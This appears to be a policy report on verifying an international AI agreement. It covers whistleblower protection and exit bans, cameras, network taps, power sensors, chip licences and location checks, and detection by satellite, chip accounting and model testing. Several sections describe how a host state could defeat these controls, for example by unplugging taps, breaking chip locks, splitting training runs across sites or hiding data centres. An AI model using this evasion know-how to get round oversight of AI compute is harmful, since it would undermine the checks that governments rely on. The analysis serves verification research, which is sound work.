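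If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people reports it is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. The chance falls to 18% with 20 people and to just under 5% with five. But real people do not decide independently. A state would pick loyal staff for secret work, and a single arrest could deter the rest from reporting.

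Automation moves projects towards the small end of that range. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues think some people would still be needed to manage, to oversee AI systems, and to build and maintain data centres. A verifier should therefore invite electricians and repair staff, as well as researchers, to the visits from the start.

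Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this training, but it would need people to do so, and any of them could become a whistleblower. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. But anyone can copy an AI system, and a small one can run on consumer hardware that no inspector tracks.

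### Whistleblowers in the draft agreement

Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid governments from punishing anyone who, in good faith, provides credible information about a violation. It would protect employees, officials, contractors and suppliers, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. The forbidden reprisals would include dismissal, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to stop a report. Governments would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would count as a violation of the agreement.

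Scher and colleagues included these protections because, in the nuclear system, neither the NPT nor the IAEA's safeguards rules protect informants from retaliation by their own government.

But two parts of Article X conflict. The agreement's technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, yet it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese violation, Beijing would get the report. The technical body could remove the engineer's name, but details in the report might still reveal who wrote it. Negotiators should exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule. The draft also lets people report directly to another government, which avoids the problem but looks much more like spying.

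American engineers would need legal protection too. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, giving trade secrets to a foreign government is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Congress would have to exempt reports to Chinese inspectors, or prosecutors could charge the engineers who make them under that law.

Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly encourage whistleblowing and declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 order from the CIA's director telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An accused employee could cite a public declaration in court, though it would not stop a government that changed its mind.

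### Exit bans

The 1951 Refugee Convention, which Scher and colleagues propose as a basis for asylum, defines a refugee as someone already outside their own country. A host state can therefore prevent whistleblowers from qualifying by holding their passports or imposing an *exit ban*, an order that stops a particular person from leaving the country. Chinese law allows exit bans on citizens whose departure the authorities believe might endanger national security or interests.

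China's AI researchers already face travel limits. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's owner was holding their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving the country after they returned for a meeting. Officials were reviewing the company's sale to Meta. Moving a company abroad evidently does not protect people who later go back.

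China's travel restrictions would prevent interviews in neutral countries and keep whistleblowers from reaching asylum, although China did not impose them to obstruct AI inspectors. An agreement could require the host state to let listed employees travel, and to explain any exit ban to the verifier within a few days. Governments would resist a complete prohibition on exit bans, since courts also use them in ordinary criminal cases. The verifier could at least track who still travels. If a laboratory's senior engineers all stop attending foreign conferences, the verifier should ask why while it still has people in the country.

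### The $20 million reward for information on Iran

On 6 November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million and "possible relocation" for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, including scientists. The State Department noted that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, according to AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). Informants would thus help provide information that inspectors could no longer collect.

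AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked the UN Secretary-General, the Security Council and the IAEA to condemn the US reward offer. He argued that it encouraged spying and made scientists targets. According to Xinhua, he also said that seeking secret information about sites already under IAEA safeguards cast doubt on the whole safeguards system.

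Scientists face real danger. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. That August, Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher it accused of passing information to Israel.

It is hard to show that the reward reduced the IAEA's access, because Iran had already kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for more than a year before the offer. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) mentions the reward alongside security concerns in the dispute over access. The Associated Press reports more precisely that Iran refused to discuss monitoring because of American military threats, and also complained about the reward.

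The reward is more likely to damage future interviews. If inspectors return, Iran can suspect any engineer who speaks to them alone of trying to earn $20 million. That will give Iran a stronger argument for putting an official in the room and engineers more reason to want one there.

Scher and colleagues think that paying whistleblowers could encourage reports, but that governments may see it as paying their citizens to defect. Governments would more easily accept a fund that both sides contribute to, with published rules, than a bounty from a rival. Intelligence agencies would still recruit informants, so the inspectorate should promise not to give those agencies the names of employees it meets. A host state would find that promise hard to believe from citizens of its main rival, which is a good reason to use interviewers from third countries even if Americans and Chinese carry out the other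 inspections.

### Asking people to take the risk

Whistleblowers who give a verifier information take most of the risk, along with their families. A foreign government can resettle a whistleblower who gets out, but it can do little for one in custody or for a parent who stayed behind.

There is still a good case for giving people a way to report. Scher and colleagues expect that some people working on a secret project would themselves fear what it might produce. They may want to warn somebody but have no safe way to do it. A report that stopped a dangerous project could also benefit the public enormously. But a verifier can easily abuse this second argument by exaggerating the danger from AI to justify asking other people to take greater risks.

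Reporting should be a free and informed choice, but that is hard to guarantee. A reward of millions of dollars may tempt people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Compulsory visits protect whistleblowers by placing everyone under a little suspicion, including employees who don't want to be involved. Scher's list also includes a rule that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. An employee who knows of such research would have to lie in writing or openly refuse to sign in front of the employer.

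To reduce these dangers, the verifier should tell employees at the first visit what it cannot do for them. It should ask only for what they remember, and never encourage them to copy files. It should avoid acting on a report in any way that would identify the source, even if that lets a violation continue for a while. This will be very hard when the violation is a training run that will finish in a month. The agreement should specify who may decide to act anyway, and the verifier should ask the source first if it can.

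After the host state ends cooperation, an international inspectorate should still read the messages it receives but stop asking people inside the country for information. By then it can offer them little except money, and the police will probably treat any contact as espionage. It can look for former employees abroad, though the host state may still be able to punish their relatives. If no reports arrive, the inspectorate should not conclude that the host state is complying, because employees may be too frightened to write.

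## Equipment left on site and how it can be cut off

Cameras can't be intimidated or prosecuted as inspectors can, but the host state controls the building, the electricity and the cable that carries the pictures out. Most monitoring equipment also needs occasional visits. Equipment can therefore replace only part of what expelled inspectors did.

Most of the devices that researchers propose for AI data centres only report to the verifier. If one stops working, the verifier learns less, but the chips keep computing. An *offline licence* also restricts what the host state can do. It is a time-limited permission that an AI chip needs to keep working, and if the verifier stops renewing it, the chip slows down or stops.

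### What each device records

Cameras and seals are the oldest of these devices. IAEA inspectors mount a camera in a housing that shows whether anyone has opened it, and many cameras store pictures until inspectors collect them. A seal is often a loop of wire or optical fibre that must be broken to open a lid or door. At the data centre with 20,000 chips, cameras could cover the loading bays and seals could close the server racks. These would help show whether chips had left, but not what the chips were computing.

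*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that the host state keep a network tap's copy of the data passing between chips, because the copy would contain trade secrets and customers' messages. The verifier would receive only cryptographic hashes, like those that protect the declarations shown to whistleblowers. The verifier could later pick random parts of the record, and the host state would have to load the stored data into an isolated computer, which would check it against the hashes and release only an agreed result. Inspectors would still have to check the wiring and guard the taps, because a tap on the wrong cable would produce valid hashes of the wrong traffic.

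If the declared work should draw 20 megawatts and the power sensors show 26, the chips are probably also doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared work could escape notice, and narrowing the error might require one sensor for every chip. Power readings also don't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as training.

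Security features inside the chips could give much more detail. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a *landmark server*, whose position the verifier knows. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, there and back, is at most 1,500 km away. The host state can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but it cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Landmark servers inside a large host state would depend on its consent. A server in Seoul could help show that a chip was near eastern China,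 but not that it was in a particular building in Beijing.

The table below shows how each device depends on people. The readiness ratings draw mainly on Ansari and on Baker and colleagues.

| Device | Who has to service it | What the verifier sees when it goes silent | Readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and seals | Inspectors, who collect recordings and examine seals | A gap in the pictures; a simple seal sends no signal at all | In routine use at nuclear sites |
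| Network taps | Inspectors and guards, who check the wiring | Hashes stop arriving | Designs exist, but the analysis is unsolved and full coverage needs new hardware |
| Power sensors | Technicians, who test and replace them | Readings stop | Building meters exist; sensors and methods for precise checks need development |
| Secure chip features | The manufacturer, through software updates | Certificates stop arriving | On sale for commercial security, but probably too weak against a state |
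| Location checks | Whoever runs the landmark servers | The chip stops answering, and may be broken, unplugged or somewhere else | Software versions possible within about a year |

The one-year estimate for location checks comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which also describes two partial substitutes for visiting inspectors. An auditor abroad could direct staff through a data centre by live video, or pick chips at random and require the owner to send them back at short notice. Video is easier to fake than a visit, especially with AI, but visiting inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, of smuggling chips to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. A return request would expose a dummy, but the owner could refuse to send anything.

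When any device in the table stops reporting, the silence alone doesn't show why. The working draft on network taps notes that even a failed hash check could result from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, and it recommends an agreed procedure for finding out which. Its design assumes that the host state wants to cheat undetected and so must avoid every mistake. A state that has just expelled the inspectors has less to hide and can unplug the taps.

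The verifier would keep the hashes it had already received. If inspectors returned, they could use those hashes to check whether the host state had altered the old data, but not to recover deleted data or learn what the chips did after the taps stopped.

### Iran's cameras, 2021–2022

When Iran shut IAEA inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, it let the agency's cameras there keep filming. Under a three-month arrangement, Iran would store the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. Otherwise it would erase them. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, until June, but the sanctions remained, so the agency could not see the recordings.

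The cameras also needed servicing, and in September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors do this and insert new memory cards, while the full ones stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. Iran still kept inspectors out of a workshop at Karaj, where an attack in June had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras and badly damaged another. Iran blamed Israel for the attack, and Iranian officials suspected that the attackers had used the cameras, which the agency denied. In December Iran agreed to replacement cameras, and the agency agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera first.

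On 8 June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 cameras stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement covered them. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had still not handed over the recordings from the workshops.

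An AI verifier could avoid the first problem by having its devices, like its inspectors, report abroad every day. It could not prevent removals like Iran's, but Iran removed the equipment it had accepted under a political deal and kept the cameras that a binding treaty required. Negotiators should therefore write each device into the agreement itself and rely as little as possible on side arrangements that the host state can let expire.

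### The Russian stations that stopped transmitting

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. Each host country runs the stations on its own territory and sends the data to an organisation in Vienna.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered missile. Two days later the Russian air-sampling stations at Dubna and Kirov, part of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, stopped transmitting. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The treaty's organisation in Vienna said that the Russian operators had reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign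 minister, said that sending the data was voluntary, and the treaty has never entered into force. By 20 August Bilibino and Zalesovo were transmitting again and sending the missing data.

Three seismic stations elsewhere, and one that detects very low-frequency sound, recorded an event that matched the explosion's time and place. Norway's radiation authority found a tiny amount of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but couldn't establish where it came from. The best evidence about the cause came from Russia's own weather service, which later named four short-lived radioactive substances in samples from the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Outside experts said these substances pointed to a nuclear reactor.

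The network could lose four stations and still record the explosion, because sound and seismic waves cross borders. If a tap inside a data centre stops, no tap in a neighbouring country can replace it, because data moving between chips doesn't cross borders. The missing air samples are a closer parallel to AI verification. The outside world most wanted to know what had exploded, and the stations that might have helped answer that stopped sending data.

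### The H20 dispute and American location rules

A host state can also object to a device before anyone switches it on. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the AI chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and the US government had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in advanced chips, and American experts who had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

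The regulator published no evidence of either. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and that autumn the government reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Security was probably not the only motive, since China also wanted to help its own chipmakers. But the suspicion that a chip could report its location was enough to justify keeping it out, and a manufacturer can hardly prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function.

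The American proposals behind the dispute have since advanced. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether smugglers have diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. The department could accept inspections, statements from companies or location signals, so the bill does not require tracking inside the chip. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

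The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

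The bill was not law as of 3 December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress might add it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December.

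Such a law would help an AI agreement by paying for the technology and testing it on a large number of chips. But it would also make location checks a tool for enforcing American export controls, which China already resents. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that since December 2025 the United States has let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. China could refuse chips that respond to location checks from American servers and still accept a jointly designed check that applied equally to chips in the United States.

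### How an offline licence works

China's regulator objected to the possibility of remote shutdown. An offline licence would build something close to it into the chip openly, by agreement. Ansari describes several designs, which share these steps:

1. The manufacturer builds the verifier's public key into the chip. With this key the chip can recognise the verifier's signature but cannot forge it.
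2. When the licence is running low, the chip generates a random number, and the data centre's operator sends that number to the verifier.
3. The verifier decides whether the host state has met its obligations, for instance by admitting inspectors. If so, it signs a licence that contains the random number and a new allowance of time or computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. An old licence would contain the wrong number, so the operator cannot use it twice.
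5. The chip counts down the allowance and stops when it reaches zero. In a design from RAND, it instead falls to 1% of its normal performance.

The licence is "offline" because the chip doesn't need a constant connection. An operator could carry the request out of a sealed building and bring the licence back on a memory stick. A kill switch, by contrast, needs a signal to reach the chip, which a host state can block by cutting a cable. If the state cuts off the verifier under a licensing scheme, no new licences arrive.

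A state that expels inspectors can therefore use the equipment only until its current licence expires. If Iran's centrifuges had needed a signed permission every month, Iran could have kept enriching for at most a month after removing the cameras. The operator of the AI data centre could keep using all 20,000 chips until their allowances ran out, so the length of the licence determines how much the host state could do before then.

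### Can a state break the lock?

The main technical objection is that the host state has the chips, and its engineers can work on them for as long as they like. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. AI chips are especially hard to protect because their designers compete on speed, and security features can slow a chip down and delay its release.

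Ansari describes one response, a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuits the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100. Physically disabling that many on each of 20,000 chips would be slow, but a flaw in their shared design could defeat them all.

Ansari also argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no chip is completely tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for devices that only report, as long as inspectors can return to check them. It is much less useful for a licence after an expulsion, because nobody from the verifier will examine the chip and the host state no longer cares whether its tampering shows. The lock then has to withstand engineers working openly. It might still delay them for months, which would be valuable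 if the verifier knew roughly how long the delay would last.

### Chips without a lock

A licence can't stop chips that companies have already bought unless those chips have suitable hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They suggest putting existing servers in locked, tamper-proof enclosures that do the same job as that hardware, but engineers have not yet built one that would keep a state out. The verifier would also have to install the enclosures while it still had access. Older chips will matter less as they wear out and newer ones outperform them, though several thousand could still train a dangerous model.

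Chips that the host state makes itself are a more lasting problem. China has its own AI chip industry, and neither China nor the United States could rely on locks installed by the other's chipmakers. Each side would need to examine the other's designs, watch production and take apart randomly chosen finished chips. If the host state expelled the inspectors, its factories could leave the lock out of new chips. The verifier would then have to limit the supply of chipmaking equipment, and this works only while a few countries control that equipment. Ansari warns that their control may end before the locks are ready.

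### Who would control the licences

A government whose economy runs on AI will not readily give a rival the power to stop its chips. The rival could demand trade concessions in return for renewing the chips' licences, or withhold every licence on the first day of a war. Even if the rival did neither, hackers could attack the computers that issue licences. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

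The usual answer is to require several governments to sign each licence. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three signatures are enough. The chips would stop only if three governments refused to sign, so neither the United States nor China could shut down the other's data centres alone. But if the host state and two loyal allies held three of the keys, they could renew the host's licences indefinitely, whatever it did to the inspectors. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing, and governments would again fear coercion.

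The choice of keyholders therefore matters as much as the number of signatures. At least one government whose signature is needed would have to be willing to offend the host state, and the agreement should specify what would justify refusing to sign. It should also cover cases where a keyholder doesn't answer because of a cyberattack or a change of government. Nobody has built a prototype of such a system.

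Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the host state issues its own licences from a few chips that the verifier monitors. The verifier would see each approval but could not block it. This would remove most of the fear of coercion and help to reveal undeclared data centres while monitoring lasted. After an expulsion, however, the host state could go on approving licences with nobody watching. The version that states would accept most easily therefore gives up the verifier's power to block licences, which is what makes them useful once inspectors have gone.

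Ansari says that licences able to withstand a hostile state still need research, and that multi-party control is speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that the chip hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began now, the new chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Any agreement that takes effect before then will have to rely mostly on cameras, meters, simple taps and location checks, all of which a host state can cut off.

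## Collecting evidence on AI from outside the country

A host state that expels inspectors and unplugs their equipment still has to house, power and cool its AI chips and replace the ones that fail. Other governments can monitor much of this without its consent. They can learn a good deal about how much compute the state has, but much less about how the state uses it.

### What satellites can find

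A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so analysts can identify it from above by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment differs at smaller sites, measuring size in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The first three columns below follow the paper's description. The last is a rough calculation that assumes each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

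| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from above | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A building of about 2,000 m² with cooling towers or chillers far too large for it | About a month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use | Nearly ten months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About eight years |

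Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite search reliable for data centres above about 10 MW, but the evidence for that figure is thin. It comes from an image classifier built by one researcher, Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A single site with 10,000 H100s, at the edge of reliable detection, could repeat that run in about four months. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The same site would pass the strictest limit in three days and the loosest in about eight years, so satellites are much better at helping to verify a loose limit than a strict one.

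A state could also split a training run between ten sites of 1,000 chips each, and none of the sites would stand out. Links between sites are slower than links inside one building, but engineers are getting better at training across them. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres.

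All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme way to hide a data centre, which is to build it underwater. Satellites would probably detect its heat only in very shallow or calm water. But large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult on the seabed. Data centres in mines or excavated caverns would be much easier to maintain. The state could pass off the digging as ordinary mining and generate the electricity on site.

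### Electricity use

A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images already show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable power. A state could bury the lines, but the work would be slow and visible to satellites. Infrared images can also help by showing the heat a site gives off.

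Electricity companies' records would reveal more, because AI chips draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. But the companies are in the host state, which can order them to keep the records secret.

Even with the records, a verifier would have trouble identifying a 10 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, though the estimate probably leaves out many in China. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A 0.1 MW site uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

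### Counting chips from the factory

A verifier can also add up the chips the host state has bought and made, subtract those it has exported or scrapped, and compare the result with the number at known sites.

Most records of imported chips are abroad. TSMC, the dominant chipmaker, is in Taiwan. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The host state cannot withhold these records by expelling investigators.

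This method can in principle detect a single missing chip, but its precision depends on whether buyers keep the chips where they said they would. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unexplained. The figures do not show that these chips went to China, although journalists and American officials have been looking into that possibility.

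### What the Epoch AI figures leave unknown

Epoch AI, a research group, tries to keep this kind of account for the whole world from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten use its estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which are really H100-equivalents. Epoch had found the sites of 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Assuming that it knew the owners of all the chips it had located, the total divides as follows:

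- about 3 million at a known site;
- about 12.7 million with a known owner but no known site;
- 1.12 million attributed to Chinese buyers as a group;
- 3.36 million belonging to other or unknown owners.

So 85% of the chips had no known site, but very few of those are likely to be hidden. Most of the 85% belong to companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose data centres Epoch had not yet catalogued. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 15% figure therefore measures how much Epoch had catalogued, and is weak evidence of how much a determined search could find. By mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites.

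The 3.36 million chips with other owners are not necessarily hidden either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 Epoch found it had overstated this category by around 1 million H100-equivalents because it had failed to subtract the chips of Oracle, an American cloud company.

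That correction is about as large as the number of chips that might remain unaccounted for, which is the figure that matters most to a verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving roughly a million. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is weaker than it looks, because a chip with a known owner can still be in the wrong country. Epoch's accounts record who bought chips, not where the buyers installed them. Epoch separately estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI compute. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch assumes between 10% and 80%, with a central guess of 25%.

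### What changes as China makes more chips

China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants, according to the US House Select Committee on China. As its production grows, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of its chips. The factory, the customer and the paperwork for a Chinese chip can all be inside China, so if China expelled investigators, outsiders would have to estimate production from imports of chipmaking machines and memory.

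Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now, because it would be too large and complex. A known factory that makes more chips than it reports is a more realistic problem, and satellite images would not reveal the extra production.

Outsiders can compare independent estimates of a country's total AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the work its AI industry appears to do. A colleague had earlier reached 2.7 million by adding up chip supplies, including foreign cloud access. The first method involves a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. Even a 10% error would be about 270,000 H100-equivalents, far more than a state would need for a secret project.

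Chip accounting also favours the United States. Nvidia is American, and most of the other important suppliers are in countries friendly to Washington. If Chinese verifiers lost access to American data centres, they could not expect these companies to share their records. An agreement could correct this by requiring suppliers to send both sides the same records, even if either side expels inspectors.

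### Trade records and other public documents

Trade records can expose smuggling because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Investigators can also use public records to identify particular shipments, though only a small fraction of them. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million.

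A host state can stop publishing its trade figures. China restricted other databases in 2023, but it has not closed everything. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show the military acquiring American chips and AI models trained on American compute. A state would presumably not publish such documents for a project it wanted to keep secret.

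Permits and company announcements help locate data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images to check these sources independently. But Epoch says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show which AI company rents it or how much of it the company rents.

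### Intelligence

No project is too small for intelligence agencies to detect. One well-placed source could reveal a single container of chips, but an agency without such a source might miss a much larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a limit for hacking or intercepted signals because concealment can suppress both.

Agencies can also track the chips. American authorities have hidden location trackers, some the size of a smartphone and others much smaller, in selected shipments of AI servers, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Resellers in China now check for them, as The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* reports. Hidden trackers are useful against smugglers, but they make it easier for China to argue that American chips are unsafe to buy.

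### Testing models the host state has released

Many Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A foreign government can test these models on its own computers, as often as it likes, without the developer finding out what it tested. The host state can stop future releases but cannot recall the copies others already have.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study Chinese frontier models, mainly for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models that autumn, it also measured their programming and cyber skills, and reported that the models lagged behind leading American ones. Investigators could use the same approach to check whether a released model has an ability that an agreement forbids.

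These tests cannot show how the developer trained the model. If a model performs better than expected for a training run within the agreed limit, the developer may have exceeded the limit, found a more efficient method, or trained the model on the answers of a stronger foreign one. A poor result doesn't prove compliance either, because the developer may have released a weaker model and kept the best one.

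Investigators abroad cannot test an unreleased model. Lohn told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model was not available for outsiders to test, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). Leading American companies tend to keep their models' weights private, so with this method, as with chip accounting, the United States can currently learn more about China than China can learn about the United States.

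### How long a secret project could last

Published estimates deal mostly with how many chips a state could hide, not how long it could hide them. A researcher at MIRI, the institute that produced Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The guess assumes that governments cooperate with a thorough search, including inspections, supplier audits and whistleblower protection. The hidden stock should shrink as chips fail if the state cannot replace them.

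The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a Chinese effort to divert chips beginning a year before an agreement. The group assumed that China would carry out the plan competently and that the United States would competently enforce the policies meant to prevent it. In the discussion of its *Plan A*, the group estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so high because the group expects the world to have far more chips by the time of the agreement. The same percentages of the 20.2 million in Epoch's accounts would be about 20,000 to 280,000.

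Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* simplifies the group's findings to an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most would be in enormous data centres, and the rest would appear in customer records. Like MIRI's guess, this estimate assumes inspectors and auditors are at work when the agreement begins. If the host state never admitted them, or expelled them before they finished counting, they would probably miss more chips.

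None of these figures measures how long it would take to find the hidden chips. Suppose that outside methods have a 5% chance of exposing a secret project each month. The number is invented, and the real chance would depend on the project's size and the host state's skill. A project that needed four months for one training run would have an 81% chance of finishing undetected (0.95^4). The chance would fall to 54% for a project that needed a year and to less than 3% for one that needed six years.

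Outside evidence is thus a poor way to stop a single run but could be a good way to stop a long research effort. Limiting the number of hidden chips makes such efforts longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute, AI systems would take about six times as long to bring about a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. But a secret project could use better algorithms that researchers elsewhere publish, which would reduce the number of chips it needs.

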